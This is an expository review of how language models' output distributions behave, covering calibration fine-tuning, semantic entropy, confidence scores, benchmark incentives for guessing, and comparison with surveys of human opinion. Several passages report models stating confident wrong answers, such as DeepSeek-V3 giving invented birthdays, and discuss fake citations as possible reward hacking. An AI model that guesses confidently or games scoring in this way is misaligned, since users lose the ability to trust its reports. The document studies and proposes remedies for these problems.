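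On open-ended prompts, the model can use the string to select only among options it generates. If its list of cities contains only ten famous capitals, choosing evenly among them still leaves out every other city. The approach increased the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, as the earlier results for DeepSeek-R1 showed, but those prompts have no known target distribution, so they can't be used to check whether the probabilities were right.

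### Training models to match a distribution

Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models to change their token probabilities directly, a method they call calibration fine-tuning. The training prompts included requests for exactly one random number from a named distribution. They used 24 families of distribution for training and 12 others for testing, and compared two versions of the method.

The soft-target version trains the model on the correct probability of every possible next token, which directly teaches shape calibration. Suppose the whole numbers from 1 to 12 are equally likely and the model writes one digit per token. Four of the twelve numbers begin with 1 (1, 10, 11 and 12), so the correct probability of "1" as the first token is 4/12, and that of "2" is 1/12. After a "1", the model should stop, add a 0, add a 1 or add a 2 with equal probability.

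The hard-target version draws numbers from the correct distribution and trains the model on them as ordinary examples. A single number provides little information about the distribution, so this version used about ten times as many training steps as the soft-target version. A typical soft-target run took about two minutes on four A100 graphics processors, and a typical hard-target run took about 18 minutes.

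#### Results on numerical targets

The researchers measured accuracy with the Wasserstein distance. For one-dimensional data, it is the average distance between the model's sorted samples and the values that a correct sample would have at the same ranks. They divided this distance by the width of the middle 90% of the target distribution, so that results are comparable across distributions with different scales.

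For most models, both versions reduced this error by a factor of two to four. Qwen3-14B's error on new families fell from 0.25 to 0.10 with soft targets and 0.12 with hard targets, and the share of valid answers rose from 95.5% to over 99.8%. Both errors are still well above the roughly 0.01 that a perfect sampler would have on a bell curve with 1,000 draws.

Adjusting the temperature of the original models generally did not match the results of training. Even when Baldelli and colleagues chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, the original model beat both trained versions only for the smallest model.

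#### Results on words and open-ended prompts

The training used only numbers, but it also changed the models' answers in words. When asked for a random weekday, the original Qwen3-14B output "Wednesday" 80% of the time. After either version of the training, its most common answer came up about 40% of the time, still nearly three times the correct 14%. For Gemma 3 27B, the four most common answers to a request for a random city fell from 74% of samples to 15% with soft targets and 24% with hard targets.

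Across 102 requests of this kind, the share of distinct answers among 100 samples rose significantly for eight of the twelve models. It fell for the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models. For Llama 3.2 3B, for example, it fell from 36% to 19% with soft targets.

This count does not measure correctness, and some of the new answers are wrong. On the NoveltyBench prompt about African capitals, the soft-target version of Qwen3-14B gave Lagos as the capital of Nigeria. NoveltyBench's utility score, which includes quality, improved for eight of the twelve models. For Qwen3-14B, it rose from 3.39 to 4.10 with soft targets. GPT-OSS-20B gave many more distinct answers, but its utility fell from 3.79 to 2.18.

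The transfer was weaker when randomness was only one part of a longer task. Baldelli and colleagues asked the models to write medical multiple-choice questions, with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. Soft-target training improved the balance for most models but made seven of them less likely to write a properly formatted question.

The training also made arithmetic reasoning substantially worse overall, possibly because it rewarded short answers without reasoning. On a combined score for five general tests, most models scored lower after the training, although Qwen3-14B improved from 0.68 to 0.72. The method is promising for medium-sized models, but anyone who applies it should check what else has changed.

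### Too little variety and too much

A model's answers can also vary more than the target distribution. If people choose tea 80% of the time and coffee 20%, a model that chooses each half the time is over-dispersed. It already has the greatest diversity possible with two answers, so training it to be more diverse would not help.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure both errors with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers match. They divide the model's value by the target's:

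C = Σ p²

R = C(model) / C(target)

R is above 1 when the model has too little variety and below 1 when it has too much. For the drinks, the target's collision probability is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and the model's is 0.50, so R is 0.74. The die that rolls a four half the time has a collision probability of 0.30, compared with 0.17 for a fair die, so its R is 1.8.

An R of 1 doesn't mean the two distributions match. A model that chose coffee 80% of the time and tea 20% would also have an R of 1, although it has the preferences backwards.

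Skobelev and colleagues prove that a close match in the distributions does guarantee a close match in variety:

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

KL divergence is the average extra surprise from predicting draws from the target with the model's probabilities instead of the correct ones. If it is 0.01 nats, the collision probabilities of the model and the target can differ by at most 0.1. Training on enough examples from the target should therefore correct either too much or too little variety, provided that it brings the model close to the target.

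Their experiments mostly support this. They trained four small models, with about 2 to 4 billion parameters, on people's answers to three opinion surveys. Three of the models began with a median R between 1.6 and 2.9, and after roughly 3,000 examples all four stayed within 10% of 1. However, a small amount of training could move R away from 1. Qwen3.5-2B's R started close to 1, rose to 2.22 on one survey after a few examples, and then recovered.

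The same four models also wrote Python programs for problems from CodeNet, a collection of people's solutions to coding tasks. Two programs rarely match exactly, so the researchers scored how similar the programs' structures were instead. Before training, programs from both Qwen models varied more than the human solutions and programs from both Gemma models varied less, with median R values from 0.74 to 1.64. All four medians moved closer to 1 after training on human solutions.

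The human programs had all been accepted as correct, but the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from mistakes. Applying this method to stories or gift ideas would require many human answers to similar prompts and a suitable measure of similarity. The experiments do not cover such tasks.

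## Using the distribution to express honest uncertainty

A user who asks a model for a date or a drug dose needs to know how likely the answer is to be right. A confidence score helps if it is calibrated, which here means, for example, that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. This differs from the entropy calibration described earlier.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

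| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 6 (30%) | 20 points |

The error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 9 percentage points.

A confidence score can have a low calibration error without helping anyone tell good answers from bad ones. This model got 67 answers right, so a confidence of 67% on every question would have had no calibration error. Researchers also measure how well a score ranks answers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much the remaining answers improve as a system withholds the least certain ones. It is 0 if the score works no better than withholding answers at random, and 1 if the worst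 answers are always withheld first.

### Three sources of confidence

The first source is token probability. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model who sang "Thriller". The most likely answers include "Michael Jackson", with a probability of 0.39, and "M. Jackson", with 0.19. Both strings name the same singer, so the model's confidence in him is their sum, 0.58, which is higher than the probability of either string.

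Measuring agreement among samples requires only the model's text output. Two of the five random samples in the same example name Michael Jackson, which gives a confidence of 40%. With so few samples, another five could easily have given 60% or 80%.

A model can also state its confidence in words, for example by writing "I'm about 80% sure". The model generates that number as text, so it may not match the output distribution. A method called P(True) combines self-assessment with the output distribution by asking the model whether a proposed answer is true and reading the probability of the token "True".

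### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures disagreement about meaning and ignores differences in wording. The calculation has three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning, using two-way entailment. The comparison takes the question into account, so "Paris" matches "The capital of France is Paris".
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares.

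Suppose seven answers say that a bridge opened in 1932 and three say 1934. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61 nats

The result doesn't depend on how the answers are worded. By contrast, the plug-in entropy of the wordings would be ln 10 = 2.30 nats if all ten answers used different words, even if they all agreed on 1932.

The idea dates from 2023. Its best-known test is *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), which aims to detect confabulations, its term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For instance, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

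The researchers used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics. They drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1, with top-p and top-k truncation, and graded a separate answer drawn at temperature 0.1.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
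| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal values | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family. The trained classifier did even worse when the test questions differed from its training questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims. A model wrote questions that each claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. They used questions rather than new versions of each sentence because one version might describe a person's family and the next their job. The averaged entropy detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

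The grouping step can cause mistakes. In one case, a model sometimes gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

Farquhar and colleagues' main version also weights each sample by its probability. *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho, 2025) points out that this biases the estimate, because likely answers already appear in more samples and the weighting counts their higher probability twice. Suppose "1932" and "1934" are the only possible answers, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and ten samples split 7 to 3. The two groups would then have weights of 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 and 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the entropy would fall from 0.61 to 0.43 nats. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, counting the samples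 in each group detected errors about as well, and it doesn't require token probabilities.

### Later comparisons and replacements

Newer tests have reduced semantic entropy's lead. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1. On questions with one correct answer, semantic entropy had an average PRR of 0.59, compared with 0.58 for the probability of a single answer. Nine or ten extra samples may therefore add little when token probabilities are available. Semantic density did best, at 0.64. It scores an answer by how much probability lies on answers close to it in meaning.

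Counting groups can also work as well as computing their entropy. When McCabe and colleagues ranked methods for detecting wrong answers, two estimates of the number of meanings, including unseen ones, beat all but one of the other text-only methods. Semantic entropy from ten samples tends to be too low, but that matters less for ranking answers than for measuring the entropy itself.

For short answers, random sampling wastes effort on duplicates. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, Fadeeva and colleagues found that 30% to 50% of the samples were repeats when answers were two to four tokens long. They replaced random sampling with beam search, which keeps the M most probable partial answers at each step and ends with M different complete answers. Each one then counts in proportion to its probability:

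uncertainty = Σ wᵢ × (1 − similarity of answer i to the chosen answer)

Here wᵢ is the probability of answer i divided by the total probability of all M answers.

Beam search ignores every answer outside the top M, which introduces a bias but removes the randomness. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that it is more accurate than random sampling whenever the M answers hold more than 1 − 1/(2√M) of the probability, which is 84% for ten answers. Only 23% of the trivia questions met this condition, but the proof assumes the worst case, so beam search can still be more accurate when the condition isn't met.

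They tested five scores on six models, with ten answers per question. Beam search improved PRR in 29 of the 30 combinations and left it unchanged to three decimal places in the other. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the PRR of the simplest score, the formula above, from 0.505 to 0.543, while semantic entropy scored 0.414. Many of the gains are smaller than the margins of error, but gains this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more. The method needs token probabilities, so it cannot be used on most leading closed models.

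Park and Cho sample randomly but lower the probability of tokens that would bring a new answer closer in meaning to an earlier one. They correct for this change by weighting each answer by its original probability divided by its altered probability. On four sets of questions, the method found more distinct meanings with the same number of samples and matched or beat the alternatives.

### Repeated false answers

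A model that gives the same false answer ten times has a semantic entropy of zero. In an example from Fadeeva and colleagues, a model was asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, which is Melbourne. The model answered Canberra in all five random samples, and beam search gave Canberra a probability of 0.90. Better sampling would measure the model's confidence in Canberra more precisely, but it would not reveal that the answer is wrong.

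*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods are flawed because they measure whether answers agree with one another, not whether they are correct. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that their method does not detect errors a model has learned from false training data.

Suppose that 40% of a model's wrong answers are as consistent as its right ones, and that a consistency score ranks all the other wrong answers below the right ones. The AUROC is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, which looks respectable even though the score cannot distinguish 40% of the errors from right answers.

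Catching such errors requires information from outside the model's own samples, like a search result or another model's answer. A second model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake, and models trained on similar text often do.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

Conversely, entropy can be high even when the model knows the answer. If a user asks for an animal that lives in the desert and the model chooses evenly among ten correct ones, its entropy is 2.30 nats, the same as if it were choosing evenly among ten guesses at a date it doesn't know.

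Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, separate the two with a formula that compares the model's distribution p with a target distribution p\*:

total uncertainty = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

The first term, aleatoric uncertainty, is the variety in the correct answers. The second, epistemic uncertainty, is the model's departure from the target and represents ignorance.

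Suppose a model answers A half the time and B half the time. Its ignorance is zero if A and B are equally good answers, and ln 2 (0.69 nats) if only A is correct. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no calculation based on that distribution alone can tell them apart. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any number of answers, K. The target distribution might equal the model's, in which case the ignorance is zero, or it might put all its probability on the model's least likely answer. The model gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K, so the ignorance is then at least ln K.

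To test methods for measuring a model's ignorance, researchers estimated target distributions for about 3,000 questions by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each correct answer together with the subject. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives targets of 0.67 and 0.33. They then measured how often each method correctly ranked two questions by the model's ignorance, where random guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on questions with one correct answer, but only 0.52 to 0.67 on questions with several.

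The choice of target makes these results harder to interpret. A model that outputs Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% of the time is always correct, but its "ignorance" is about 0.9 nats. A model that outputs a wrong princess a third of the time, and otherwise outputs Elsa and Anna in the target two-to-one ratio, has an ignorance of only 0.4 nats, even though it is worse for a user who wants any correct name.

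*Why Don't You Know?* avoids this problem by grading answers as right or wrong. Its 539 sets of questions each contain one with a single answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer. For example, people checked that "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" accepts either faction. The vague versions leave out essential details, and the only correct response is to ask for clarification. These are some of the average PRR scores:

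| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and vague questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Probability of one answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

All 16 methods did worse on average when questions had several right answers, though none became useless. But for Qwen 2.5 14B, seven of the methods did slightly better on those questions.

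Vague questions caused the opposite error. The models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one interpretation and repeated it, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Entropy can therefore be high when the answer is good and low when the question has no single answer. A smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, limited to methods that need only text, found the same decline.

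#### Attempts to separate them

Since the distribution of answers is not enough, several methods use additional information. One, called iterative prompting, puts the model's first answer into the prompt and asks the question again. In theory, the first answer should not affect the second if the model knows the subject, but may sway it if the model is guessing. Tomov and colleagues tested this method on the part of their data where questions have several right answers even when clearly phrased, and it scored only 0.53 to 0.60.

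Another method compared answers from three different models, on the theory that the answers differ more when the models lack the relevant knowledge. It scored at least 0.85 on questions with one answer but about 0.50 on the same multi-answer questions. Predicting missing knowledge from a model's internal values worked slightly better on the multi-answer questions, but its scores of up to 0.65 are still a weak signal.

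Detecting vague questions looks more promising. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) has a model list possible meanings of a question instead of sampling answers. "Who won the championship in 2024?" has many interpretations, even if a model always answers with the same team. The paper reports that this method detects ambiguity better and generates far fewer tokens. But it doesn't address questions like the one about desert animals, which have one clear meaning and many right answers.

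Developers often know what kind of question their application will ask, so they can judge when entropy is informative. High entropy is a reasonable warning sign when a question has one right answer, such as a date of birth or the result of a calculation. It is a poor one for a request for examples, which has many good answers.

### What post-training does to confidence

OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) is the classic evidence that post-training can make a model less calibrated. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the expected calibration error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. The increase of about 7 percentage points is modest, but it made the error about ten times as large.

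Post-training can cause overconfidence by rewarding the top answer and pushing its probability toward 1. If that were the only change, a higher temperature could often correct it. With two options, a temperature of 2 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.81 and leaves the ranking of questions by confidence unchanged. If post-training also makes this ranking less accurate, the problem is more serious, because changing the temperature can't fix the ranking when there are only two options.

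Recent results suggest that post-training often weakens the ranking too. Fadeeva and colleagues' PRR scores allow a comparison of base and post-trained versions of three models:

| Model | Probability of one answer: base | Post-trained | Semantic entropy: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

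Tomov and colleagues tested semantic entropy on single-answer questions. Post-training lowered its score from 0.91 to 0.76 for a larger Gemma model and from 0.87 to 0.73 for a Qwen model, but raised it from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B. These comparisons are imperfect because post-training also changes which questions a model gets wrong. Without token probabilities, outsiders can't repeat the GPT-4 measurement on most of today's leading models.

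Some loss of calibration may be desirable. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in the sense used for base models, where calibration means matching the training text. Suppose a model has never seen someone's birthday. A calibrated base model spreads its probability over all the dates, so almost any date it produces will be wrong. A good assistant moves that probability to "I don't know", although the training text would rarely continue that way. The assistant can still be calibrated in another sense, if its stated confidence matches how often the answers it gives are correct.

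### Stated doubt and sampled variation

A model's wording often doesn't show how much its answers vary across samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong, without expressing any doubt. A user who saw only one of these replies would have had no reason to distrust it.

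*Why Don't You Know?* supports the same conclusion. Its five models never declined to answer a question with one or several right answers unless they were prompted to, even though they got some of those questions wrong.

Asking the model for a confidence score works better, but how well depends on the model. On questions with one answer, stated confidence had a PRR of 0.86 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.44 for Gemma 3 12B. On questions with several right answers, its performance remained competitive for GPT-4.1 but dropped sharply for Llama 3.3 70B. When some questions were vague, however, it was the best of the 16 methods for Llama 3.3 70B, so stated confidence can contain information that the samples lack.

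These scores compare stated confidence and sample agreement with correctness, but not with each other. To compare the two, a researcher would ask the model for an answer and a confidence score, draw perhaps 50 fresh answers to the same question, and count how many agree with the first. If the model's stated confidence is 90% and only 60% of the samples agree, it overstates the agreement by 30 points, whether or not the answer is right.

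Closing that gap would not always make the model's stated confidence more accurate. For the model that named Canberra with a probability of 0.90, a stated confidence of 90% would match its distribution, but 50% would mislead the user less.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors to two stages of training, the first of which is learning to predict text. They prove that a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. That share is again the Good-Turing estimate. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof covers base models that closely match their training text, and doesn't show that an assistant must make the same errors.

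The second stage of the argument is that the errors persist because of how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 40% sure of an answer gains 0.4 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Guessing raises the expected score whenever the answer has any chance of being right. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but answered over three-quarters of the questions wrongly. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining more.

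The proposed remedy is to give credit for abstaining and to state the scoring rule in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining t, guessing beats abstaining on average only when the model's chance of being right is above t. Giving 0 for abstaining and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer sets the same threshold. With t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points, and a model with a 40% chance of being right would lose 1.4 points on average by guessing.

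The 2026 paper tests the incentives on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This two-sample consistency check reduced errors for every model but also reduced accuracy.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 70% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time. Two independent samples are both right 49% of the time, both wrong 9% of the time, and different 42% of the time. If the model abstains whenever the samples differ, its errors fall from 30% to 9%, but its accuracy also falls from 70% to 49%, so it would score lower on an ordinary leaderboard. If abstaining earned 0.75 points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, its average score would instead rise from 0.70 to 0.81.

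#### Objections

The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how much of the guessing in current models comes from benchmarks. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them experimentally. A model might invent a citation because it cannot recall a real one, because training rewarded it for giving one, or for both reasons.

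*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) supports giving models credit for abstaining and describes a more direct way scoring could affect their behavior. When developers train a model on a benchmark such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model earns no reward for declining to answer. But the paper argues that better scoring would not address one cause of the problem, so developers would also have to train models for honesty.

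*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises the more fundamental objection that a language model cannot detect when its answer lacks a factual basis, so rewarding abstention would only teach it another pattern of words. As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.79, which would have been impossible if models' distributions contained no information about their errors. The objection is stronger for errors that a model makes consistently, because better incentives can't help it abstain if nothing distinguishes those errors from its correct answers.

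Developers can reward abstention without waiting for benchmarks to change. *I-CALM* (2026) states the rewards for answering and abstaining in an existing model's prompt, with no retraining. This changes the output distribution for that prompt only, so a developer would have to include the rewards in every prompt where abstention matters.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the firm Artificial Analysis, separates wrong answers from abstentions. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

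Differences this large among leading models suggest that frequent guessing is not inevitable. They don't show whether training, instructions or something else is responsible.

Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 had a rate of nearly nine in ten and a record accuracy of 57% in spring 2026, so it was wrong on a little under 40% of all questions. A model with 90% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 59% would give wrong answers to about 6% of questions, nearly the same as a model with 50% accuracy and a rate of 11%.

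The rate also doesn't describe an output distribution. Suppose two models fail on the same 40 questions and each has a rate of 50%. The first always abstains on 20 of them and always gives the same false answer to each of the others. The second has a 50% chance of abstaining on each of the 40, and otherwise gives a different false answer each time. Repeated sampling would expose the second model's guesses but not the first's. To tell the models apart, a tester would have to ask each question many times and record how often the model abstains, how often it repeats an answer, and how often that answer is right.

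## Comparing a model's answers with the range of human views

Many questions have no correct answer, but a survey can record the range of people's opinions on them. Researchers can compare a model's output distribution with the survey results, much as they compare its dice rolls with a fair die. A model can reflect a range of views in more than one way, and the right measurement depends on which one researchers want.

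Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three kinds of pluralism:

| Kind | What the model does | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable views | How many of the reasonable views the answer includes, and how many unreasonable ones |
| Steerable | Answers from a given perspective on request | How faithfully the answers reflect each perspective |
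| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | The distance between the two distributions |

The first kind takes its name from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.

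A single answer can be enough to measure Overton pluralism. Measuring distributional pluralism requires the output distribution, and measuring steerable pluralism requires new answers for every perspective, because each instruction changes the prompt. These kinds of pluralism can also conflict. For example, a model that lists every view in every answer cannot also give one view to half its users and another to the rest.

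All three need human answers to compare against. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends stating whether success means matching a whole population, a country or a smaller group. A model that matches Americans overall may still be far from the views of Japanese people or American widows.

### Two distances between opinions

Suppose a survey asks people how much they trust scientists, and 50% answer "a lot", 30% "some" and 20% "none". A model that always answers "a lot" passes a test that checks only for the most common human answer. Total variation distance compares the whole distributions:

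TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of people who choose answer i, and qᵢ is the model's probability of giving it. For this model, the distance is

½ × (|0.5 − 1| + |0.3 − 0| + |0.2 − 0|) = 0.5

Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions match. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

Total variation distance ignores the order of the answers, which matters for a scale. Suppose everyone surveyed chooses "a great deal" from a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" both have a total variation distance of 1 from the public, although the first is much closer to public opinion. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue for the Wasserstein distance, which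 also counts how far the probability has to move. By this measure, the first model is one step away from the public and the second is three.

For answers one step apart, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps between the cumulative curves:

W = Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|

In the question about scientists, a model that always answers "a lot" would have to move 0.3 of its probability by one step and 0.2 by two, so W = 0.7.

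| Model's answers | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Always "a lot" | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Always "some" | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Always "none" | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| Each answer a third of the time | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Choosing evenly at random beats every constant answer on both measures, even though it requires no knowledge of public opinion. A model therefore has to beat this baseline before its score is evidence that it knows anything about people's views.

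The Wasserstein distance assumes equal steps between adjacent answers, so "some" is as far from "a lot" as it is from "none". It makes no sense for unordered answers, such as a choice between political parties, where total variation is the better measure.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and read the token probabilities of the answer letters. They then converted the Wasserstein distance into a score between 0 and 1:

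alignment = 1 − W / (number of answers − 1)

The model that always trusts scientists "a lot" would score 1 − 0.7/2 = 0.65.

On most topics, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. Training on human feedback widened the gap. The score for matching political moderates was 0.79 for OpenAI's base model davinci and 0.71 for its post-trained text-davinci-003, which gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually brought its answers closer to that group's, but only modestly.

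Esin Durmus and colleagues introduced GlobalOpinionQA, also in 2023, using questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's surveys of other countries. A 2026 review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, describes both datasets as widely used.

Sorensen and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA to compare base models with their post-trained versions. They measured the Jensen-Shannon distance, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence, between each model's answers and those of people in Japan, the United States and Germany. Post-training increased the distance in every comparison. For the American answers, it rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3.

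### Describing opinions and sampling them

How a researcher obtains the distribution can matter more than the choice of model. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared reading the token probabilities of the answer letters, asking the model to write a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and asking it to state the percentages.

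The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The model had to match particular groups, such as Republicans or women. These are average total variation distances:

| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
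| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

An even split between the answers scored 0.363. On the same questions, GPT-4 did much worse than that by one method and much better by another. Its token probabilities were heavily concentrated on one or two answers. The early finding that models match public opinion poorly is accurate for answers sampled from them, but it understates how well they can report people's opinions.

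The sequences are at a disadvantage because even 30 draws from the correct distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. They are also not independent samples.

Meister and colleagues recommend that anyone simulating a survey have the model output a percentage for each answer, then use a separate program to draw answers from those percentages. This works when a researcher has a list of possible answers. It doesn't change the response a user gets when asking the model for its opinion.

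The stated percentages are still rough. On the two American datasets, GPT-4's estimates were an average distance of 0.204 from the actual distributions, compared with 0.250 for paid workers who guessed the same distributions. Meister and colleagues find GPT-4's lead unimpressive, because people are poor at guessing the opposing party's opinions and nobody would base social science on such guesses.

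### SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests. They scored 45 models by how much better they did than an even split U:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, U))

A perfect match scores 100 and an even split scores 0. By this formula, a model that always answers "a lot" would score −200, because its distance of 0.5 is three times that of an even split. The benchmark instead divides by the even split's average distance across the whole dataset, which avoids dividing by a number at or near zero when people are about evenly split on a question.

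The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Extra reasoning made little difference, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 with a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens. Models did best on ordinary survey questions. Even the leading models often did worse than an even split on conspiracy beliefs, manipulative personality traits and ratings of jokes. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training discourages models from expressing such views, even in a simulation.

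The effect of post-training depended on how much people disagreed. Across 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people gave the same answer. The benefit disappeared when the entropy of the human answers reached about 80% of its maximum. For a yes-or-no question, that is a split of roughly 76 to 24. Above that level, post-training made the match worse. The 50/30/20 split has 94% of the maximum entropy for three answers, so it is in the range where base models did better.

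These comparisons vary the measurement method as well as the training. Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the base models but asked the post-trained models to state percentages. They chose the better method for each kind of model, which is a sensible way to measure its best performance. However, the post-trained models' scores therefore describe their knowledge of human answers rather than their output distributions. Sampling those models' answers would probably have shown a larger loss on divisive questions.

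The newest models tested are from 2025. Scores rose with model size and with performance on general knowledge tests, so today's leading models may well do better.

### Training on survey answers

Training can bring a model's output distribution closer to public opinion. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B on OpinionQA, using the survey percentages as the target probabilities for the answer letters. On questions held back from training, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the survey's fell from 0.22 to 0.13.

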